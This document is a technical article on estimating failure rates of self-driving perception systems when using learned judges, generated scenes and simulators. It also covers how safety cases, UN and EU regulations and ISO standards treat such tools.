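Suppose people label 2,000 frames and find 40 failures, and the judge flags 20 of those 40 and nothing else. On these frames the judge's failure rate is 1.0% and the true rate is 2.0%, so the tester adds one percentage point to the judge's rate on the large sample. If that rate is also 1.0%, the corrected estimate is 2.0%.

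The labels alone would give the same estimate, but with more uncertainty. The 95% interval for the combined method is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the judge's verdicts / *N*),

where *n* is the number of labelled frames and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. With labels alone, the expression under the root is the variance of the human verdicts divided by *n*. That variance is 0.0196 in the example, whereas the differences have a variance of only 0.0099, because the people and the judge disagree on just 20 frames. The combined interval runs from about 1.6% to 2.4%, compared with 1.4% to 2.6% from the labels alone. Without the judge, the tester would need almost 4,000 labels to get an interval as narrow.

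The labelled frames must be a random sample. If people check only the frames that the judge flagged, they will confirm every flag but miss the other half of the failures. The correction also makes the judge only as accurate as the people who label the frames, so a pedestrian in the dark whom they all miss remains undetected.

The method corrects for the judge's errors but not the generator's, because it assumes that both samples come from the same source. Estimating the failure rate on the road therefore requires both samples to come from real operation. If the 100,000 frames came from a generator that makes easy scenes, the judge might flag only 0.1% of them. Adding the one-percentage-point correction from real frames would then give 1.1%, about half the true rate. Using labelled generated frames for the correction instead would give a correct failure rate for generated frames, which may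 be far from the rate on the road. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain differences between the two samples, but no adjustment can account for scenes that the generator never makes.

Another problem is that the formula can give too narrow an interval when failures are very rare. If the judge flags 0.01% of the 100,000 frames and agrees with people on all 2,000 labelled ones, the differences have no variance, and the formula gives an interval of about 0.004% to 0.016%. But that agreement is also compatible with the judge missing failures on up to 0.15% of frames. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide intervals that hold for small samples, and a tester should use those here. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of labels, and likewise found these formulas least accurate when the labelled sample was very small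 and the predictions were very good.

A tester who only wants to know whether the failure rate is below a limit can adjust the limit instead of the estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this for judges of language models:

limit for the judge's flags = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × limit for true failures.

The judge in the example detects half the failures and raises no false alarms. To show that fewer than 1% of frames are failures, the tester would need the judge to flag fewer than 0.5%, with a margin for the uncertainty in both rates. These rates depend on the scenes. A judge that detects half the failures in ordinary traffic may detect far fewer at night, so a tester should not apply rates measured in one kind of driving to another.

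### How many labels can a judge replace?

In the example, the judge was worth about as much as doubling the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this is close to the most a tester can expect in many cases. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many frames the judge grades, its help is worth at most multiplying the number of labels by

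1 / (1 − ρ²).

When failures are rare, ρ² is roughly the share of failures that the judge flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. The judge in the example flags half the failures and all its flags are correct, so ρ² is about 0.5 and the limit is about 2. To be worth ten times the labels, a judge would need a ρ² of 0.9, which it could reach by flagging 95% of the failures with 95% of its flags correct.

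Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. This limit does not apply to the example, where the detector errs on 2% of frames and the judge on 1%. For a judge that makes half as many errors as the model, their limit is a factor of four. The gain in the example is still just under two because the judge misses half the failures.

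The gain can be smaller. In the earlier worked example, where the judge and the detector had the same error rates on easy and hard scenes, the judge flagged 62% of the failures, but half its flags were false alarms. Using that judge would help only about as much as having 1.4 times as many labels. In experiments with language models answering multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found gains above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Judges that gave a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict did somewhat better.

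A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge in the example also raised false alarms on 3% of all frames, the combined interval would be about 40% wider than the one from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judge a weight between zero and one, based on how well its verdicts match the labels. With the best weight, using this judge would narrow the interval as much as adding about 13% more labels.

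Choosing which frames to label can improve the estimate more than adding a judge does. In the earlier worked example, 5% of scenes were hard and accounted for about 95% of the errors. A random sample of 2,000 frames would contain about 100 hard ones. If the tester instead labels 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy frames and weights the two failure rates by how common each kind of scene is on the road, the estimate is as precise as one from nearly 14,000 random labels. This works only if the tester can recognize the hard scenes in advance and knows how common they are, which is true of night driving but not of an undiscovered blind spot.

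The tester also has to repeat the labelling for each new version of the detector. The judge may share a larger fraction of the new version's errors, so the old correction may be too small. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating every pair of model and judge with correct answers.

### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

The same formula can correct a simulator's results if the tester runs some scenes both in reality and in simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot arms with a method called SureSim, which pairs each physical trial with a simulation of the same object in the same position. The simulated score takes the place of the judge's verdict, and the average difference between the paired real and simulated scores corrects the average over many further simulations.

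One experiment tested a robot policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to move other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 physical trials, each paired with a simulation, and 700 extra simulations, the confidence interval for the average score was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the physical trials alone. Reaching the same width without simulations would have required more physical trials, so the combined method saved more than 25% of them. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, which in theory could halve the number of physical trials needed. The actual saving was smaller, probably in part because the method used more conservative intervals that remain valid for small samples.

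The benefit depended on the correlation. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and simulation saved about 20% of the trials. When the team left out the one starting position that was hard both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation saved none.

SureSim's estimate still depends on where the extra scenes come from. The real trials used about 120 objects, but most of the extra simulations used objects from an online library, some of them generated by a text-to-3D model. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate will be too high, and the paired trials won't show this because they include only the real objects. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally draw both sets from one large collection of real objects with matching 3D models.

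*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) comes closer to this design. It draws all its scenes from one distribution, runs physical trials on a random subset and tests the rest only in simulation. It rebuilds the real scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a photographed scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs.

For driving, recorded trips can supply the extra scenes. In Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, researchers at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford replay driving logs in a simulator, so ordinary and unusual scenes keep the frequencies they had on the road. With *n* paired scenes and *k* scenes that are only simulated, the variance of the best estimate is

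(1 − ρ² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × variance from the real results alone.

If ρ is 0.7, nine extra simulations for each pair reduce the variance by 44%, and unlimited simulations would reduce it by 49%. A tester therefore soon gains more by improving the simulations than by running more of them. The team also trains a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one, which can raise the correlation but uses up some of the pairs.

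Replayed logs contain only what the fleet has encountered, so if no log includes a pedestrian with a mirror, the extra simulations do not include one either. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages, and that measuring rare extremes and targeting known failures are separate tasks.

Chen and Weng (2026) present another extension in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, which uses simulators alongside physical trials and gives intervals that stay valid even if the tester checks the results after every physical trial and stops early. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) allows entirely invented samples, though it develops the method for text. These samples help when their errors predict the errors on real data, but very poor ones bring little or no benefit. All these methods need real results to correct the artificial ones. Simply pooling the two can bias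 the analysis (*Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, 2026).

### How many encounters does a rare hazard require?

An average over ordinary driving reveals little about a hazard that almost never occurs, so the tester has to count encounters with the hazard itself. The rule of three, applied earlier to a run of passes, also applies to these encounters. After *n* independent encounters without a failure, the tester can claim at 95% confidence that the detector's failure rate on that hazard is below about 3/*n*. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, use a version of this calculation to plan test drives.

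If a car meets a pedestrian carrying a large mirror once per million kilometres, it must drive about 3 billion kilometres to meet 3,000 of them. The tester needs that many encounters without a miss to show that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of these pedestrians. Waymo's nearly 200 million autonomous miles, about 320 million kilometres, would include about 320 encounters. If the detector missed none of the 320, the tester could claim only that it misses fewer than about 0.9%.

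Even a good detector can easily fail this test. The table shows how many encounters the tester needs if the plan allows some misses, and how often two detectors that meet the 0.1% target would pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Distance | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 billion km | 22% | 74% |
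| 1 | 4,740 | 4.7 billion km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 billion km | 39% | 97% |

The tester has to choose the number of allowed misses before the test. Otherwise, a tester who sees a miss can keep extending the test until the result looks acceptable.

Passing at 95% confidence also doesn't mean that a detector has a 95% chance of meeting the target. In an example from Berk and colleagues, 20% of the systems that companies test meet the target, and half of those pass. The others fall just short, so 5% of them pass by luck. Out of 100 systems, 10 that meet the target and 4 that don't would pass, so almost 30% of the 14 released systems would miss the target.

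The encounters also have to be independent. A sensor that fails in one measurement is likely to fail in the next, for example because a low sun is blinding it, so a hundred frames of one pedestrian with a mirror count as roughly one encounter.

A tester can avoid much of the driving by splitting the risk into two parts:

failures per kilometre = encounters per kilometre × share of encounters that the detector gets wrong.

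Road data can show how often the hazard occurs. About 100 recorded encounters, or 100 million kilometres of driving in this example, would determine that frequency to within roughly 20%. Staged tests can then measure the share of encounters that the detector gets wrong, as long as the tests vary as much as real encounters do. Three thousand crossings with the same mirror on the same street would not be enough. Generated scenes can add variety, but their failure rate must be corrected using real scenes. Testers can also measure the frequency only of hazards that somebody has thought to look for.

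### Estimating the share of unseen hazards

The codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how much a sample has left out. Suppose a fleet has logged 500 hazard encounters and sorted them into types, such as a pedestrian carrying a large object or an animal on the road. If 40 of these encounters are of types that appear only once in the log, the Good–Turing estimate is

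share of future encounters of unseen types ≈ types seen once / all encounters = 40/500 = 8%.

Of the 500 encounters in the log, 40 are of a type that does not appear among the other 499. If the next encounter is like those already in the log, it therefore has about an 8% chance of being a new type. The 95% interval extends roughly two to four percentage points either way, depending on how many types appear exactly twice.

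This estimate measures the gap in the road log. To measure the generator's gap, the tester can count how many of the same 500 encounters are of types missing from the generated tests. If the count is 60, the generated tests miss about 12% of encounters. Adding those types to the tests would close the known part of the gap. But about 8% of future encounters would still be of types missing from the log, and the tester would not know whether the generator produces those types.

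The method assumes future driving resembles the logged driving, so it can fail when the fleet moves to a snowy city. It also depends on how finely the tester sorts the encounters. If "pedestrian carrying a large object" covers both ladders and mirrors, a log with many ladders will appear to have covered mirrors. If the detector selects which encounters enter the log, hazards it always misses will be absent from both the log and the estimate. The 8% also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen hazards are, and they could cause most of the failures.

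### Comparing two lists of failures

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. For a detector, one catch is the list of failure types from generated tests and the other is the list from road data. The estimate is

total types ≈ types from generated tests × types from road data / types on both lists.

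If the generated tests reveal 40 types and the road data contain 30, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. The road data contain 10 of the 40 types from the generated tests, or a quarter. If they also contain a quarter of all types, their 30 types imply a total of 120. The two lists contain 60 different types, so an estimated 60 remain undiscovered. With only 10 shared types, the uncertainty is large, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 70 to 160.

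This calculation assumes that finding a failure type one way does not change the chance of finding it the other way. Shared blind spots violate this assumption and make the estimate too low. If there were another 100 types that the generator cannot draw and nobody notices on the road, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 120 although the true total would be 220. Common failures also lower the estimate, because both methods find them easily, which enlarges the overlap.

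Some mistakes push the estimate up instead. If one engineer writes "missed person behind mirror" and another writes "missed partly hidden pedestrian" for the same type of failure, the overlap looks too small. The same happens if the team designs the generated tests to avoid situations in the road data. If the team copies failures from the road into the generator, the overlap is too large. The lists therefore have to come from separate searches, and the failures in both have to be sorted by the same rules. Even then, a tester should treat the result as a rough minimum, because the generated tests and the road logs probably share some blind spots.

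### Estimating sensor errors without correct answers

Testers can apply the same reasoning to sensors, which would remove the need for labels. Suppose a camera system detects 9,000 pedestrians, a lidar system detects 9,500, and both detect 8,800 of the same people. If neither system raises false alarms and their misses are independent, there were about 9,000 × 9,500 / 8,800 = 9,716 pedestrians. Together the systems detected 9,700 different people, so both missed only about 16. The camera missed an estimated 716 pedestrians, or 7.4%.

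If there were another 200 pedestrians whom both systems missed for a common reason, such as mirrors that confuse the camera and deflect the laser, the recorded detections would not change, so neither would the estimates. But the camera's true miss rate would be 9.2%, and the number of people missed by both systems would be about 216 instead of 16.

With three sensors, a tester can also allow for false alarms. For each place and moment, the sensors can produce eight patterns of detection, from none to all three. The shares of these patterns add up to one, so they provide seven independent numbers. If the sensors' errors are independent, that is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: how often an object is present, and each sensor's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Allowing two sensors to share errors adds an eighth unknown, and the data no longer suffice without a further assumption.

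Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, include such dependence in their model. On synthetic data, the model recovered the sensors' reliability correctly as long as it described the dependence adequately. They identify the main difficulty as checking whether that description is adequate when the correct answers are unknown.

Results on real data are mixed. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) compared the method's estimates for five sensors with human labels and high-resolution lidar, and found that they were of the same order of magnitude. Estimates this rough could help a tester notice a very bad sensor, but they are too imprecise to prove that a good one meets a strict target. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability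 Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, obtained close estimates on Waymo data, but the results were not robust to changes in the method's settings.

A study of lane-keeping systems shows how hard it is to find independent signals. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the dashboard display reports that the car can no longer detect the lane markings. They had no correct answers to compare the display against, so they combined it with two other signals, the confidence of a separate vision system and the driver's steering. Using about 37,000 seconds of difficult driving and assuming the signals' errors were independent, they estimated that the display reports only 47% of the seconds in which the markings are hard to perceive.

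But drivers also steer on curves, and the vision system's confidence tended to be lower there too. The two signals therefore share a cause, although the model assumes they do not. The 47% is also close to the 45% that Yang and colleagues get by treating the vision system as correct. The result is good evidence that the display often disagrees with another vision system, but weaker evidence about how often the display is wrong.

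Testing redundant perception systems would take far less data if their failures were independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) argue that directly proving better-than-human driving would take more labelled data than is technically or economically feasible. Developers therefore often test redundant subsystems separately. To show directly that two systems fail together less than once in 100 million cases, a tester would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure. If the systems were independent, the tester would only need to show that each fails less than once in 10,000 cases, which takes about 30,000 cases.

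A modest number of labels can reveal a large violation of this assumption. In the camera and lidar example, people could pick 500 pedestrians at random from the recordings, using later frames to identify them and without seeing either system's output. If the misses were independent, the two systems would share about one miss among the 500. With the 200 additional shared misses, they would share about 11.

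## How should a safety case treat generated tests and learned judges?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a driverless taxi is safe enough for a particular city, and divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support. One of these might be that the detector rarely misses partly hidden pedestrians.

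A generated test is better evidence that developers searched hard for failures than that few failures remain. The existing rules for cars call for much of the information an assessor would need to judge whether few failures remain, but they don't directly address errors that a generator, judge and detector share.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them is a global technical regulation. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each participating country is expected to start bringing such a regulation into its own law, and must give notice if it decides it cannot.

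The other is a draft UN Regulation on vehicle approvals, provisionally numbered 185. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on July 30, 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of participating countries object.

Manufacturers will have to submit a safety case, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The evidence comes from virtual, track and road tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the draft regulation's paragraphs on coverage, which is how fully the tests represent the conditions the car will meet. The manufacturer has to state its methods, metrics and targets for coverage, and assessors check whether the three kinds of test together cover enough. Foretellix sells software for measuring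 coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading of these requirements.

One of the quoted paragraphs allows manufacturers to measure coverage on the scenarios that serve as input to a test. A generated test could then get credit for scenes it never contained. If a tester requests 1,000 pedestrians with mirrors and the generator draws 1,000 pedestrians with shopping bags, the list of prompts still shows full coverage. A safety case should count scenes only after somebody has checked a sample of the images.

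The paragraphs Foretellix quotes don't mention learned generators or judges. A June 2026 proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. A separate UN group is writing a reference document on AI in vehicles, listed by GlobalAutoRegs for submission in June 2027.

### How the EU assesses a simulator

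The EU already has detailed rules for simulation. Regulation 2022/1426, published on EUR-Lex, lets a manufacturer use virtual tests to support approval of a driverless vehicle if it can show that its simulation tools are credible. The manufacturer must

- store every version of the tools that produced data for certification
- document the data it used to validate and calibrate the models
- state the assumptions and known limitations
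- compare simulated results with real ones, using measures such as detection rate
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary.

It collects this information in a "simulation handbook", and the approval authority can check the simulator with physical tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking but left these requirements unchanged.

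Much of this would also help an assessor examine a world model. For instance, a simulator that uses randomness must be able to repeat a run exactly, and a tester can make this possible by saving the random noise along with the model. Other requirements suit hand-written simulators better. Engineers can check a vehicle-movement program against the equations it implements, but a world model has no such equations. The validation scenarios must also be sufficient to show that the simulator will perform the same way outside them. That is difficult to show for a learned simulator. The one that Quevedo and colleagues tested greatly overestimated how well unfamiliar robot behaviour would work.

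The regulation's credibility rules do not mention learned or generative models. They require records of the data used to build the simulator, but no comparison with the data used to train the car's perception model, so a manufacturer could meet them without finding out whether both datasets have the same gaps. It is also unclear whether a VLM that scores the finished videos counts as a simulation tool. If it does, the storage rule could be hard to meet when the VLM runs on another company's servers, because the manufacturer has no copy to store.

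### Could the tool hide a fault, and would anyone notice?

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, has a method for deciding how far to trust a software tool. It rates each use of a tool in two ways. Tool impact, as Siemens explains, is whether the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one. A use is rated TI1 if there is a good argument that neither can happen, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is the level of confidence that somebody or something will prevent or notice a wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives the ratings as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else.

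Together these ratings determine the tool confidence level, or TCL. A tool rated TI1 is always TCL1, which requires no further work. A tool rated TI2 is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, matching its detection rating, and the developer must qualify it if it is TCL2 or TCL3. The chipmaker Renesas applies the same steps to AI development tools.

The tester has to state what a learned generator is for before classifying it. Suppose developers use it only to find failures, check each failure by hand and claim nothing from the passes. TI1 is then defensible, because a gap in the generator's output, such as never drawing mirrors, cannot weaken the safety case. If they also retrain the detector on the generated images, the generator could introduce errors into the detector, and the rating becomes TI2.

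If the safety case uses the passes as evidence that failures are rare, the impact rating is TI2, because a fault can go undetected when the generator leaves out a hazard. The log doesn't show that a scene is missing, so the detection rating is TD3 unless the tester compares the generated scenes with outside evidence, such as road records.

A label oracle also gets TI2, since it can repeat the detector's mistake. The shared mistake looks like an ordinary pass, which again suggests TD3. People can improve the rating by labelling a random sample of passes. In the earlier worked example, 800 of about 97,400 passes were hidden failures, so a random 500 passes would contain about four. That would reveal a general problem with the judge but would probably miss a blind spot that affects one scene in a million.

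| Tool and its use | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, only to find failures that people check | TI1 | Makes no difference | TCL1 |
| Generator, to show that failures are rare | TI2 | TD3, or TD2 if testers compare its scenes with road records and hazard lists | TCL3 or TCL2 |
| Validator that discards images | TI2 | TD3, or TD1 if people review all the discarded images | TCL3 or TCL1 |
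| Label oracle | TI2 | TD3, or TD2 if people label a large random sample of passes | TCL3 or TCL2 |

These ratings are judgements, because the standard does not attach numbers to "high" and "medium" confidence. A second learned judge should not improve a rating unless the tester has measured how often the two judges make the same mistakes.

The tool rules in ISO 26262 contain nothing specific to learned generators or judges, but they offer four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its makers developed it, validation of the tool itself, and development under a safety standard. A record of use is weak evidence for a learned judge, because its users would not have noticed the failures it missed. Validation fits better, but it requires a specification. A generator that cannot draw a carried mirror is malfunctioning only if its specification includes carried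 mirrors, so the tester should write the required hazards into the specification.

### Looking for shared causes

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that the standard calls for independent parallel redundancy in the most safety-critical software. Developers who claim that two components are independent have to support the claim with a dependent-failure analysis, described in part 9 of the standard. They look for common causes that could make both components fail, and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one component causes a fault in the other.

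This analysis covers parts of the vehicle, but a tester can also apply it to the models that test the vehicle. Training a detector and a judge on the same labels creates a possible common cause of failure. If a VLM writes the captions for a generator's training images and later judges its output, the VLM's mistakes can cascade into the generator. The tester can list such links for each pair of models, including shared datasets, pretrained networks and labelling rules.

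An empty list would not prove independence, as Zhang's results for VLMs with different image encoders suggest. A tester can use the list to decide where to look for shared errors and human labels to estimate how common they are.

### Unknown hazards and AI components

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the car works as designed. ISO 21448, a companion standard to ISO 26262, covers this kind of danger. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, and developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios to an acceptable level.

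Generated tests are most useful for known hazards. They can also reveal unknown hazards by combining things in ways nobody planned, but a safety case needs real driving records to estimate how many hazards remain unknown. The standard's guidance on machine learning mainly concerns the driving function itself, not learned models that generate or judge its tests.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and comes closest to addressing this problem. It has chapters on safety arguments for AI, datasets, and confidence in the tools for building AI systems. A manufacturer could use these chapters to organize the evidence about a generator or judge. However, the document does not specify how to measure the number of errors such a model shares with the detector it tests, or set a limit on that number.

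### A proposal for qualifying VLMs

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, September 2026) proposes testing VLMs before anyone uses them in a car's perception system or as judges. The study used 1,000 daytime images from a car's front camera in Boston. Two people listed the road users and traffic lights in each image. Three VLMs then did the same under identical rules, and a program compared the lists.

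| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a completely correct list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Objects overlooked | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Objects invented | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |

All three models overlooked more objects than they invented, and overlooking an object is the more dangerous error for a judge. The models are older, so their error rates may not apply to current ones, but a tester could use the same procedure on any VLM.

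The team also tried having one VLM check another. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o compared the first answer with the other four. This check flagged 98% of the wrong answers but also 92% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong answers, was about 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that figure is hard to interpret because it is based on counting 690 of LLaVA's answers as correct, although only 78 were completely correct in the main experiment. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues warn that a VLM judge can also hallucinate, and recommend testing it against human labels first.

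The test has no images taken at night or in bad weather. The two annotators agreed perfectly, but each checked the other's labels instead of labelling the images independently, so both could have missed the same objects. The proposal does not use ISO 26262's tool confidence levels.

More importantly for a safety case, the test measures how often a VLM errs, but not how often it makes the same errors as a detector. A tester could measure this overlap by running the detector on the same images and counting how many of the objects it misses are also missed by the VLM. If the detector missed 200 objects and the VLM missed 120 of them, the VLM would fail to catch 60% of the detector's misses, however accurate it was overall.

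### When does a second line of evidence help?

Safety cases often support an important claim with two separate lines of evidence, such as road tests and generated tests. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) compares this practice to using two versions of a program, because a weakness in one argument, like a fault in one version, may not affect the other.

Suppose each of two lines of evidence has a 10% chance of being unsound. If the causes are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. But suppose both lines use labels from annotators who follow the same rule about half-hidden people, and there is a 4% chance that this rule leaves out people who matter, which would make both lines unsound. If each line's total chance is still 10% and the other causes are independent, the chance that both are unsound is about 4.4%. Adding more lines that use the same labels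 cannot bring the chance that all of them are unsound below 4%.

In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a claim about a safety system that was supported by testing and by formal verification (checking a program mathematically). In one plausible example, adding the second line of evidence cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. They also found that a second line of evidence can lower confidence in the claim even when it is entirely favourable.

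An invented example with a learned judge shows how this can happen. Suppose that a good detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 and a bad one misses one in 1,000. The judge either works perfectly or is blind and passes everything. After seeing the road evidence, an assessor gives these probabilities to the four combinations:

| | Judge works | Judge is blind |
|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 85% | 5% |
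| Bad detector | 3% | 7% |

The assessor is therefore 90% confident that the detector is good. A generated test of 10,000 scenes with no reported failures raises this confidence to 92%, mainly because a working judge would almost certainly have exposed a bad detector. Confidence falls to 84% after 100,000 scenes without a reported failure, and to 42% after a million.

Even a good detector would fail about 10 times in a million scenes, and a working judge would almost certainly have reported at least one failure. The clean result therefore suggests that the judge probably can't recognize these failures. Because the detector and judge learned from similar data, that is also evidence that the detector is bad.

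The effect depends on these assumptions. If the assessor thought the detector might be good enough never to fail, the clean result would be less suspicious. Littlewood and Wright did not claim that the effect occurs when real experts assess real systems, but a tester can still guard against it by planting known errors and checking that the judge detects them.

### Rewriting "no failures in a million generated scenes"

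On its own, this claim does not specify which scenes the test covered, who or what decided that there were no failures, or whether the result applies to the road. With invented numbers, a more defensible version might read:

> Detector version 4.2 had no confirmed failures on one million generated scenes covering 36 listed hazards. The judge flagged 2,100 scenes, but human reviewers found that all were false alarms. Reviewers also labelled a random 3,000 of the scenes the judge passed, without seeing the detector's or the judge's output, and found no missed pedestrians. At 95% confidence, the detector fails on less than 0.1% of the scenes this pipeline produces with this mix of hazards, but this is not a failure rate for the road. The test gives no evidence about four other hazards that the generator could not draw, including a pedestrian carrying a large mirror.

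The limit of 0.1% comes entirely from the 3,000 human labels. If people had labelled 3,000 random scenes from the same pipeline and found no failures, they could have claimed the same limit without running the other 997,000. The larger test is still useful as a search for failures.

An assessor would also need the following information to check the claim:

1. **Data lineage.** For the detector, the generator and each judge, the manufacturer should list the training data, the pretrained networks and the source of the labels or captions, and mark everything that two models share. If a vendor will not disclose this, the safety case should treat the models as possibly sharing blind spots.
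2. **Discarded inputs.** The manufacturer should report how many images the validator rejected for each hazard, and how many of a random sample people considered fair. If the validator rejected 30,000 images and 12% of the sample were fair, the test lost about 3,600 fair scenes.
3. **Hazards that the generator could not draw.** The list should come from road records and engineering analysis, not only from the prompts that worked. Each missing hazard needs other evidence, such as a staged test, or a restriction on where and when the car may drive.
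4. **Human checks.** The assessor needs to know how many images people labelled, how the tester chose them, whether the labellers saw a model's answer first, and how often they disagreed or could not tell. The results on planted errors belong here too.

The claim applies only to the model versions used in the test, so the tester has to repeat the human checks after changing the detector, the generator or a judge.

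Road experience can also show that the hazard list was incomplete. Under the EU rules, manufacturers report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios every year, and within a month if they have to change the system to remove an unreasonable risk. If a reported scenario is missing from the 36 hazards in the claim, the manufacturer should add it and check whether the generator can produce it.
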